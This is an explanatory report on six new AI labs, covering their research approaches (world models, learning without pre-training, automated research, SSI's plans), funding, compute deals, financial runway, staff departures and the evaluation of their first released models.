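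AMI Labs wants to build world models, which take a description of a scene and a possible action, such as pushing a cup to the left, and predict what the scene will be like afterwards. LeCun's preferred design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder turns the first part of a video into a list of numbers that describes the scene, and a second encoder does the same for what comes next. A predictor then predicts the second list from the first, and training reduces the distance between its prediction and the actual list.

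The system doesn't have to predict individual pixels, so the encoders can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as where every leaf on a tree will be a second from now. But they could also leave out so much that both produce the same list for every scene. The predictor would then always be right, and the system would have learned nothing. One common remedy is to make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, instead of training it directly to reduce the error.

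A language model also learns a lot about the physical world, but it learns from descriptions and is trained to predict words, while a world model is trained to predict what will happen next. To act, a system with a world model considers several sequences of actions, predicts where each will lead, takes the first step of the best one, and observes the result before choosing again.

LeCun's former colleagues at Meta tried this in 2025 with a model called V-JEPA 2. After training on more than a million hours of video and then 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, the model could control arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. Meta reported that it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. The method works for short movements, but longer plans are harder because each prediction builds on the one before, so mistakes accumulate, much as LeCun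 says they do in language models.

### Learning from experience

Ineffable Intelligence goes further by giving up human examples entirely. Fortune (2026) found from company records that it was formed in November 2025, while Silver's web page still said he led a team at DeepMind. Its investors give the most detailed description of the plan. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for the venture firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin call the intended system a "superlearner" that uses "No pre-training. No imitation." It would learn everything, including basic movement and scientific discoveries, from the consequences of its own actions.

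Silver's earlier work shows how this can happen. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, studied human games before it practised against itself. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. For each position, its neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search program then explored where those moves led and usually found a better move than the network had suggested. After each game, training adjusted the network to better predict the search's preferred moves and the actual winner, and the improved network made the next search stronger. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

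In this case, human examples had held the program back. Silver generalizes from this, calling human data a fossil fuel that developers will use up. A system that copies people may also struggle to go beyond what they know. Nvidia, which is working with Ineffable on its computing infrastructure, describes the promise as turning "computation into new knowledge".

Go makes this easier because simulating it takes little compute, the rules are exact, and every game has a winner, so even a complete beginner gets useful feedback. Most other tasks give a beginner nothing to learn from. An agent that picks randomly from 50,000 tokens has about a 1 in 10^47 chance of writing a particular ten-token sentence, so it would almost never write a valid proof and get a reward. Pre-training solves this for language models, because a model trained on many proofs will sometimes write a correct one. Even AlphaProof,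 the DeepMind mathematics system that Silver helped create, started from a pre-trained language model.

Ineffable therefore has to build environments where a beginner agent can progress in small steps. Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence*, another investor's page, mentions "engineering environments", where a simulator could test whether a bridge holds or a circuit works. It is less clear how such an agent would learn history, law or ordinary conversation, which exist mainly in what people say and write.

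Frontier developers already use reinforcement learning heavily, so Ineffable differs from them in leaving out pre-training. Sutskever also thinks that pre-training will run out of data, but he has doubts about replacing it with agents that compete against each other, as AlphaGo Zero's copies did. He said in 2025 that these agents develop only a narrow set of skills, such as negotiation and strategy.

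### Automating research

Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, says Discovery Loop aims to build AI that can solve important problems in machine learning, science and engineering. He had earlier described the approach as a way to "automate the experimental loop", according to pharmaphorum's *Google defectors set up AI-based scientific method company*. The system would propose an experiment, run it, evaluate the result and use it to choose the next one. Small (2026), in *Four Top Google Scientists Are Leaving to Start Their Own AI Company*, reported that Google would take a stake and provide computing power for the first year.

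The reasoning, according to the software company Pinggy's blog, is that researchers can manage only a few experiments at once, and that each takes a lot of manual setup. A system that did every step itself could run thousands of cycles where a laboratory now runs dozens, and a cycle could take minutes instead of days. Discovery Loop is starting with machine learning research, where the whole experiment happens on a computer.

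How much time this saves depends on how long the experiment itself takes to run. Suppose a cycle takes three days of human work and one day of computing. If AI does the human part instantly, the cycle still takes a day, so research goes at most four times faster unless the lab buys more chips and runs more experiments in parallel. In biology, cells still take time to grow. Choosing better experiments would help in both cases, possibly more than choosing them quickly.

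Dean wrote in December 2026 that the company had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and that its staff were "at least 10x as productive per person as what we have seen elsewhere". *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) quotes him as basing the productivity claim on "various metrics", so outsiders cannot check it. The loop count measures only activity, since a loop can run perfectly without discovering anything.

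Discovery Loop is the hardest of the six to call an AGI lab. Its stated goal does not mention general intelligence, and FutureSearch expects it to rely more on other companies' frontier models than on building its own. But a system that could improve machine learning by itself would be a short route to more general AI, no matter whose models it started from.

### SSI and the straight shot

Safe Superintelligence announced itself in 2024 as the first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product". It promised to avoid product cycles and short-term commercial pressure, and to keep safety ahead of capability. The company explained why it would not sell anything, but not how it would build superintelligence.

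In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they learn to new situations. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each attempt. Evolution might explain why people learn so well when a task relies on vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Sutskever therefore thinks that people have a better general way of learning, and that a machine could have one too.

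One candidate is a value function, an estimate of how well a task is going before the final result is known. A learner driver can tell immediately that a turn is going badly, while a model in ordinary reinforcement learning may have to finish a long task before it gets any signal. But Sutskever thinks value functions would mainly make learning faster and poor generalization is the deeper problem. He has ideas about how to fix it but would not discuss them, so outsiders can assess only his account of the problem.

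Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. "Maybe," Sutskever replied. He still liked being able to ignore the "rat race" of the market, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs, but he said the plan might change for two reasons. The research could take a long time, and he thought it valuable for people to see powerful AI in use, because an essay about such a system can't prepare them the way the system itself can. He said that over the past year he had come to care more about releasing AI gradually.

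He also changed what the single product would be, from a finished mind that can already do every job to something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", eager and quick but knowing little, which would learn to be a doctor or a programmer after its release. Even a straight shot would then involve a gradual release and a period of trial and error. This makes the plan more realistic, but it also brings SSI much closer to its competitors, who release a system, see what goes wrong and improve it.

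In July 2026, the press release announcing Nvidia's investment in SSI and a large supply of chips still called the company a straight-shot lab with one product (Nvidia, 2026). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides, had said that a first model would arrive within days. It did not, and FutureSearch later found that SSI still had not released a model, a paper or a product.

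Investors may have had some influence, but there is little evidence of it, and Sutskever had given his own reasons nine months earlier. His argument for showing people powerful AI is good whether or not it suits his shareholders. So far, SSI's stated plan has changed more than its actions.

### Who is trying to make money

In January 2026, TechCrunch's *A new test for AI labs* proposed a partly joking scale for companies that build their own models. It rates how hard a company is trying to make money, whether or not it succeeds. Level 5 companies, which include the large incumbents, are "already making millions of dollars every day". Level 4 labs have "a detailed multi-stage plan to become the richest human beings on Earth". Level 3 labs have promising product ideas that they will reveal in time, Level 2 labs have the outline of a plan, and Level 1 labs are more interested in self-fulfilment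 than in wealth.

Discovery Loop did not exist when TechCrunch wrote this, and several of the others have changed since. By December 2026 their own statements and products supported roughly these positions:

| Lab | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | 4 | sells a training service and has its own model for customers to adapt |
| Reflection AI | 4 | has chosen its customers and plans to charge them for what they build on free weights |
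| Discovery Loop | 3 | shares early results with a few companies but has described no product |
| AMI Labs | 2 | names possible uses in robotics and industry, but puts long-term research first |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 1 | describes a scientific goal and no product |
| SSI | 1 | Sutskever said the answer to how it will make money "will reveal itself" |

Reflection's level is the most debatable, because giving away the main product is an unusual way to make money. TechCrunch points out that funding is so plentiful that a lab can more or less choose its level, since investors often don't insist on a business plan. The labs with the most unusual methods are mostly near the bottom because nobody can sell a method that doesn't work yet. As a result, the companies making the boldest scientific claims have the fewest customers who could find fault with them.

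### Whether backing a neolab is a bet against fast progress

FutureSearch argues that investors in these labs "do not believe in recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are trying to automate AI research. If they succeed soon, the companies with the best models and the most chips will also have the best automated researchers, and their lead will grow. A small lab with a ten-year plan would then finish far too late to compete. Its backers must therefore expect language models to level off, and FutureSearch says that every such prediction so far has been "spectacularly wrong". It thinks OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence before any of the new labs has "anything serious".

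FutureSearch helped write the timelines behind *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid progress, so it is not a neutral observer. But some of the founders agree with its description of their bet. Sutskever told Patel that present methods would "go some distance and then peter out". They would keep improving and could earn "stupendous revenue", but would not produce a system that learns as well as a person. He expected such a system in 5 to 20 years, between about 2030 and 2045. FutureSearch's earlier work put superhuman AI at around 2031, within that range, so the two disagree mainly about the method.

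A year later, progress with current methods showed no sign of stopping. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter on AI, that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof was originally 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

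That result is hard to reconcile with LeCun's formula. A model would have to average no more than about one error per 25 million lines to have an even chance of writing 17.4 million lines without a mistake. Claude did not need to be that accurate, because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can try again, which keeps errors from accumulating.

Mathematics is also the field where answers are easiest to check, so the proof is weaker evidence about tasks that have no checker. GPT-6 Astra's strong results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are more relevant to Sutskever's point, because they make it hard to argue that current models can't handle anything new. But they don't show how much training the model needed first, and part of Sutskever's complaint was that people need far less. Neither result has much bearing on LeCun's claim about the physical world.

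There is less public evidence for the labs' alternatives. SSI has shown its research to Nvidia, which then invested, but Nvidia also sells SSI its chips. Ineffable has not shown a superlearner to anyone outside the company. The strongest results for these methods, AlphaGo Zero and V-JEPA 2, came from large companies before the new labs existed.

The evidence is more mixed on whether research will soon automate itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but might not. Dean's figures, if they are right, suggest that automated research already works well. They also fit badly with FutureSearch's argument, because Discovery Loop's backers are betting on automated research, which they supposedly don't believe in. FutureSearch acknowledges that Discovery Loop is different, but asks whether it could use its automated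 researchers to get ahead or would end up selling them to a company that could.

The argument is weakest on what investors believe. Suppose a fund pays $1 billion for a fifth of a lab, and thinks the lab has a 95% chance of being worthless and a 5% chance of being worth $200 billion. Ignoring later investors' shares, the fund's stake has an expected value of $2 billion, so the investment makes sense even though the fund thinks it will probably lose its money. The fund only has to think that a stall, or a surprise from a small lab, is possible.

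Some investors seem to be hedging this way. Alphabet owns one frontier developer, holds shares in Anthropic, and has also backed SSI, Ineffable and Discovery Loop. LeCun, who thinks language models are a dead end, invested his own money in Discovery Loop. A backer can also profit from a lab that never reaches the frontier. FutureSearch itself thinks Thinking Machines could become "a great business" without reaching it, and Character.AI's investors made money when Google hired its founders.

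FutureSearch is therefore right about when most of these labs would win, but wrong to infer that their backers expect it to happen. Its doubts about the labs themselves are harder to answer, because even a correct new idea might not be enough. Sutskever argued that a small lab has enough computing power to find one. AlexNet, the program that started the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips, and the first transformers used no more than 64. Larger companies also use much of their computing power to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. Patel replied that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised by then. He added that the transformer became important only after others had tested it at increasingly large scales.

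By July 2026 Sutskever was saying that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up" and needed "a big NVIDIA computer" to do it. He had also conceded to Patel that once one company releases a better kind of system, the others will know it is possible and try to work out how it was done. If AI speeds up research as much as FutureSearch expects, those companies will work it out sooner, and they already have the chips to build it.

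## Money, computing power and staff, 2025 to 2026

Nvidia provided about $5 billion of its own money along with the "big NVIDIA computer" that Sutskever wanted in July 2026. By December the six labs had raised a total of about $18 billion. Nearly two thirds of it went to SSI, AMI Labs, Ineffable and Discovery Loop, which had no products to sell. The total is large for such young companies, but only about a seventh of PitchBook's figure for Anthropic alone.

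### What the six labs raised

| Lab | Rounds | Last known valuation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | $1 billion, September 2024; $2 billion, April 2025; about $5 billion from Nvidia, July 2026 | $32 billion, April 2025 | about $8 billion |
| Thinking Machines | $2 billion, July 2025; undisclosed sum from Nvidia, March 2026 | $12 billion, July 2025 | more than $2 billion |
| Reflection AI | $130 million, March 2025; $2 billion, October 2025; about $2.5 billion, March 2026 | $27.5 billion, March 2026 | about $4.6 billion |
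| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | about $4.5 billion, March 2026 | $1.03 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion, first half of 2026 | $5.1 billion, first half of 2026 | $1.1 billion |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | not disclosed | $1.2 billion |

Some of these figures are better confirmed than others. Dean announced Discovery Loop's round himself, and Reuters' report (2026) gives the same sum. Reflection also announced its October 2025 round, according to Reuters' *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI raises $2 billion in funding*. But the figures for its March 2026 round come from data companies such as Sacra, and FutureSearch treats only $2.13 billion of Reflection's total as firmly confirmed. Nvidia and SSI never published the size of their deal. Seetharaman got the figure from a person briefed on the deal, as reported in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya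 Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (2026).

A company's valuation is the price per share in its latest funding round multiplied by its total number of shares. In March 2026, Reflection's investors reportedly agreed to value the company at $25 billion before their investment. Their $2.5 billion raised the valuation to $27.5 billion and bought them about 9% of the company. Nobody had offered to buy the whole company for $27.5 billion, and Reflection did not have that much to spend.

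Founders can give up very different amounts of ownership for the same sum of money. AMI Labs gave up about 23% of its shares for $1.03 billion, while SSI gave up about 6% for $2 billion. SSI's $32 billion valuation predates Nvidia's latest investment, and the price Nvidia paid per share is not public.

### Payment in stages

A lab may not receive the full sum in the headline at once. Investors often pay large commitments in stages, as the lab reaches milestones such as hiring a certain number of people or finishing a model. *英伟达50亿美元砸向AI初创企业* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, says this is usual for commitments as large as Nvidia's to SSI.

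In the best-known plan of this kind, NVIDIA (2025) announced in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a frontier developer, "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed". The plan was for at least 10 gigawatts of data centres. If the payments were equal, OpenAI would get $10 billion for each gigawatt, and nothing for those it never built. The announcement was a letter of intent, so even the first payment depended on a later contract.

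Funding a lab in stages protects the investor, who can stop paying if the work goes badly. But the lab may lose funding just when a failed experiment has made it hardest to raise more. SSI has not said whether its $5 billion comes in stages, so outsiders don't know how much of it the lab has received.

Some of the money may be credits rather than cash, because a cloud company can pay for its shares in a lab partly with credits for using its computers. A lab can't use credits to pay salaries or rent a competitor's chips, so $100 million in credits is worth less to it than $100 million in cash. FutureSearch lowered its forecasts of how much several of these labs will raise, partly because it expects them to rely on credits to which nobody assigns a dollar value.

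### Suppliers that invest in their customers

In March 2026, Nvidia announced a plan to deploy at least one gigawatt of its new Vera Rubin systems for Thinking Machines, starting early in 2027. Nvidia also made a "significant" investment in the lab. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, which is 19 times Thinking Machines' confirmed funding, so another company will presumably have to own the data centre and rent it to the lab. Spread over five years, a rough guess at the useful life of the chips, $38 billion comes to $7.6 billion a year before electricity.

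Thinking Machines can afford a gigawatt of computing power only if it finds many more customers or raises far more money. FutureSearch forecasts that the lab will have 0.9 gigawatts at the end of 2028, with a range from 0.15 to 1.8. The forecast implies that the lab is slightly more likely than not to have less than a gigawatt nearly two years after deliveries are due to begin.

The agreement with SSI gives Nvidia shares in the company and a customer. Nvidia says the two companies will also work together on its current and future chips. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI expects to have ten times as much compute within 12 months. The companies reached the agreement in a few weeks.

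Nvidia also won SSI's business from a rival. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to 余 (2026), *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*. Google had won that business in much the same way. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in April 2025 that both chip makers had bought shares in the lab. The same week, Google's cloud business announced that it would sell SSI access to its chips. A lab that two suppliers want can bargain with them, which gives it some protection against depending on either.

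Reflection rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX, whose Colossus 2 data centre is in Memphis. Nvidia invested about $800 million in Reflection in 2025, enough to cover a little over five months of the rent. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, points out that Nvidia is on both sides of the trade, since it helps to fund the customer that rents its hardware.

### Whether the money goes in circles

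Critics call this circular financing. Suppose a chip maker invests $1 billion in a lab. The lab spends most of the money renting computers, and the company that owns them uses $600 million of the rent to buy more chips from the same chip maker. If the chips cost 30% of their price to make, or $180 million, the chip maker has paid out $1.18 billion and received $600 million, leaving it with $580 million less cash. But it can report $600 million in sales and owns $1 billion of shares in the lab.

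If the lab succeeds, the chip maker has a good investment and a growing customer, but if it fails, the chip maker's shares in the lab are worthless and it has lost $580 million. The chip maker's own shareholders may also have been misled, because they took the $600 million in sales as evidence of demand for its chips, when the chip maker had supplied the money itself.

第一财经 reports that critics say such deals blur the line between suppliers and customers and make chip makers' revenue harder to trust. A week before the SSI announcement, Nvidia's competitor AMD said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia's shares fell by 5% on the day of the SSI announcement, and the cost of insuring its five-year debt against default rose by as much as 0.14 percentage points, the largest daily rise since active trading in those contracts began in November 2025.

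The SSI deal can't explain much of that fall. Nvidia's shares dropped 5%, cutting its value by more than $200 billion, over 40 times what it was investing in SSI. AMD's shares fell slightly more. Investors had larger commitments to worry about, because Nvidia was reportedly discussing AI infrastructure deals worth more than $750 billion in total, including a guarantee of up to $250 billion for computing power that OpenAI wanted to rent.

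Nvidia answered similar criticism in a November 2025 memo to analysts, arguing that its investments were small compared with its revenue and that the companies it backed earned most of their own revenue from customers other than Nvidia. The first argument is sound for a deal like SSI's. Nvidia sold more than $50 billion of data-centre chips in a single quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. The second argument doesn't apply to SSI, because it has no customers.

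Defenders of suppliers' investments in labs can also say that labs need the money for computers. Radical Ventures, which benefits when suppliers help fund its companies, says venture capital alone is rarely enough to pay for frontier-scale compute. Shares are also safer for everyone else than loans, because a lab that fails owes its shareholders nothing, so the damage is less likely to spread. In the late 1990s, makers of telephone equipment such as Lucent lent their customers money to buy it, and lost heavily when many of those customers went bankrupt.

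Circular financing is therefore a more serious worry for the largest deals than for Nvidia's investments in small labs, which can't inflate Nvidia's sales by much. A lab that gets both cash and chips from the same company faces a different risk, because it could lose both at once if it falls out with that company or merely disappoints it.

### How long Reflection's money lasts

Reflection has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month from July 2026 to the end of 2029. If it had all $4.6 billion in the bank when the payments started, and spent it on nothing else, its runway (how long its money lasts at its present rate of spending) would be about 31 months, until January 2029.

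Reflection also has about 230 employees. Companies like this rarely publish what they pay, but $1 million a year per person, including taxes and offices, is a reasonable guess for well-paid researchers and engineers. That adds about $19 million a month and cuts the runway to 27 months. Staff costs make little difference because Reflection's rent for computing power is much larger, at about $650,000 per employee per month.

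A growing compute bill makes much more difference. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training grows 3.5-fold a year, or about 11% a month. If Reflection's compute bill grew at that rate from July 2026, the bill for the 13th month alone would be about $525 million.

| What Reflection pays for | Runway from July 2026 | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million a month for compute | 31 months | January 2029 |
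| the same, plus 230 staff at $1 million a year | 27 months | October 2028 |
| staff, and a compute bill that doubles each year | 17 months | December 2027 |
| staff, and a compute bill that grows 3.5-fold each year | 14 months | August 2027 |

Even these figures probably overstate the starting balance, because Reflection had been spending for more than two years by July 2026. If it had only the $2.13 billion that FutureSearch considers firmly confirmed, rent and staff would use it up in less than 13 months. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, also mentions several billion-dollar compute agreements, so Reflection may have compute costs beyond the SpaceX rent. However, it has contracts with US government agencies, and any revenue from them would make its money last longer.

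Over its full term, the SpaceX agreement would cost about $6.3 billion, which is $1.7 billion more than Reflection has raised. Reflection could sign it because either side can leave with 90 days' notice, a term that Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks Multibillion-Dollar Computing Deal With Reflection* (2026) also reports. After the first three months, Reflection is therefore committed at any time to about $450 million in further payments. But SpaceX could also leave if a richer customer wanted the chips, and Reflection would then have three months to find other chips, possibly in the middle of training a model.

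Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, more than eight times Reflection's rent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). All the money Reflection has raised would cover less than four months of those payments. Anthropic's contract has the same 90-day notice period, but Anthropic has large revenues and other suppliers to fall back on.

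In October 2026, three months after Reflection's payments began, Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report of early talks between Nvidia and Reflection. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) described one option in which Nvidia would take Reflection's staff and technology without a full purchase, much like the licence-and-hire deals of 2024. The talks don't show that Reflection was running out of money, but a lab with payments like these has to start looking for new investment long before its existing funding runs out.

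### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to show that a frontier model could be cheap, which would make these pressures matter much less. The technical report for its V3 model put the cost of training at $5.576 million, and DeepSeek's own tests showed that V3 was competitive with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. When DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025, investors were alarmed, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day.

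DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to meet American export rules.

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
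| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The figure is believable because outsiders can roughly check it. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, and DeepSeek said it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Dividing this by the pre-training time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H800 can do at most about 990 trillion per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with the 8-bit numbers DeepSeek mostly used. DeepSeek therefore needed 17% to 35% of the chips' theoretical maximum, which is a normal level of efficiency. Anyone can confirm the parameter count from the weights, but outsiders have to trust DeepSeek's token count.

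People misunderstood what the $5.6 million covered. DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data. The figure also left out salaries and the price of the machines. V3 trained on 2,048 H800 chips, which would cost about $60 million at $30,000 each, and DeepSeek had many more. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had been buying chips by the thousand since before ChatGPT was released. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost well over $1 billion.

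Many people added to the confusion by applying the V3 figure to R1. DeepSeek later reported that the additional training for R1 had cost $294,000. That number is also real, but it too leaves out nearly everything a new lab would have to pay for, including V3.

If the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by three quarters a year, as Epoch AI estimates, training a model as good as V3 would cost about $350,000 two years after V3's release. But few customers would pay much for a model at the level of December 2024.

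Newer models close to the frontier have had low reported costs too. In November 2025 CNBC reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot's chief executive said that the number was not official, and that the cost was hard to state because so much of it went to research and experiments. Leading American developers were spending far more on a single run. Axios reported the same month that training a frontier-sized model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and might soon approach $1 billion. At Epoch AI's growth rate, a run that cost $300 million in November 2025 would cost about $1 billion a year later.

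A small lab could easily afford the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, which cost $5.6 million. Reflection's rent to SpaceX comes to that much every 27 hours. A small lab would have more difficulty paying for the research needed to decide what goes into that run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, and only a minority of that went to the final training of the models it released. DeepSeek showed that good engineering can save a great deal, and its published methods save other labs some of the experiments, but it did not show that a company can reach the frontier for $5.6 million.

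### How large developers recruit from small labs

Money for chips doesn't help a lab much if the people who know how to use them leave. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg tried to buy SSI while rebuilding Meta's AI research, but Sutskever turned him down. Daniel Gross, SSI's co-founder and chief executive, left at the end of June and joined Meta. Sutskever took over as chief executive, and another co-founder, Daniel Levy, became president. Sutskever later told Patel that Gross was the only person from SSI to join Meta.

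Thinking Machines lost more staff. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Zuckerberg also approached Murati about buying her company, and when she declined, Meta contacted more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees. The newspaper reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder who had worked at Meta, a package that could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that account. Tulloch stayed at first but left for Meta in October 2025.

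On 14 January 2026, Murati announced that Thinking Machines had parted ways with Barret Zoph, its chief technology officer and another co-founder. Within about an hour, OpenAI announced that Zoph was returning, as were Luke Metz, also a Thinking Machines co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz, a researcher. Thinking Machines had now lost three of its six co-founders less than a year after its launch.

People also move from large companies to independent labs. Zoph's replacement, Soumith Chintala, had helped create PyTorch at Meta and had left the company only a few months earlier. Reflection grew from about 60 people in late 2025 to about 230 a year later. Discovery Loop's four founders all came from Google, and Dean says the company had thousands of applications within a day of its launch. It interviewed more than 400 people and had a team of 43 by December 2026. Small labs can attract people, but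 keeping the most sought-after ones is harder because large companies can pay much more.

### Why a few departures matter

SSI has about 50 employees and a last published valuation of $32 billion, or about $640 million per employee. 第一财经 describes investors' trust in SSI as largely trust in Sutskever himself. Unlike a company with products, SSI would have no customers or revenue if he left, only its chips, its cash and what the remaining researchers knew.

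Researchers' knowledge is particularly important in a lab that doesn't publish. Much of it is about what failed, such as which designs stopped improving at a larger scale and which promising results came from a bug. Someone who has spent a year learning this can save a new employer months of experiments without taking any documents. Trade secret law protects a company's confidential methods, but not a researcher's general skill and judgement. California, where most of these companies have offices, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid people to join a competitor.

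Departures can also lead to more departures. Suppose an engineer owns 0.1% of a lab that investors value at $12 billion. The shares are worth $12 million on paper, but the engineer probably can't sell them until the lab goes public, gets bought or arranges a special sale. Then two founders leave, and the engineer guesses that the next investors will pay only half as much, which would make the shares worth perhaps $6 million. A large company's offer of $10 million in easily sold shares, which looked poor a week earlier, now looks good. If the engineer accepts it, the team gets slightly weaker, and everyone who remains has to make the same calculation.

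OpenAI and Google have also lost well-known researchers, including most of the founders in this group. But they have thousands of other employees, as well as products that people pay for, and the value of their shares depends much less on individual resignations.

The departures may have hurt Thinking Machines' fundraising. In November 2025 Bloomberg reported that the lab was discussing a new round at a valuation of about $50 billion, roughly four times its value in July. FutureSearch still counts only the original $2 billion as confirmed, besides an investment from Nvidia of undisclosed size. The departures may not be the main reason for the lab's fundraising difficulties, because a $50 billion valuation would have been hard to justify for a lab with one new product even if everyone had stayed.

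Both labs survived these departures. Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines two months after Zoph and Metz left, and the lab went on to release its own model. SSI got its $5 billion a year after losing Gross. He had run the business side while Sutskever led the research, so his departure was only a mild test of how a lab fares after losing the people its investors were backing.

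## The new labs' first models are measured, 2026

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026, and Reflection released Beam on 16 October. Outsiders could now judge two of the six labs by testing their models, instead of by their founders and investors. In May, Subquadratic, a much less famous start-up, had made a bolder claim than either lab when it said it could remove most of the cost of processing very long texts with a language model.

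### Inkling

Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, the router in most of Inkling's layers picks six of 256 experts, and two more always run. This design lets the model store a lot of knowledge without becoming too expensive to run.

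Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It then trained the model on examples generated by other companies' open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and finished with reinforcement learning on more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change or sell the model.

Thinking Machines said in its announcement that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*), and recommended it as a base for customers to adapt. *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that the company did not plan to make money from Inkling itself. The company's revenue comes from Tinker, whose customers include the hedge fund Bridgewater. A customer who wants to retrain a model for one job can reasonably accept a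 weaker starting point if it is cheap to run and easy to change.

Anyone can download Inkling, but few people have the hardware to run it. The full version needs about two terabytes of graphics memory, or 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026). A compressed version needs 600 gigabytes. So most people who wanted to know how good Inkling was had to use a hosted copy or rely on an evaluator.

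*Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave Inkling a score of 41 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests. The previous best American open model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 38. But GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51. That week, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59.

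Inkling did better on some kinds of work than its total score suggests. On a test of office tasks, it was rated 1,238, against 1,190 for Kimi K2.6. These ratings work like chess ratings, so a 48-point lead means Inkling's work should win about 57% of direct comparisons. Inkling also wrote less, averaging 25,000 tokens per task, compared with 37,000 to 43,000 for three leading Chinese models.

### What a 63% hallucination rate means

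Artificial Analysis also reported a hallucination rate of 63% for Inkling, though this is not the share of its answers that were false. The figure comes from a test introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which measures both what a model knows and whether it recognises what it doesn't know. The test has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and the model may decline to answer.

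Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining. Out of every 100 questions, Inkling got 40 right. Of the other 60, it answered about 38 wrongly and declined about 22. According to Artificial Analysis, the test's overall score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, so Inkling scored 40 minus 38, or +2.

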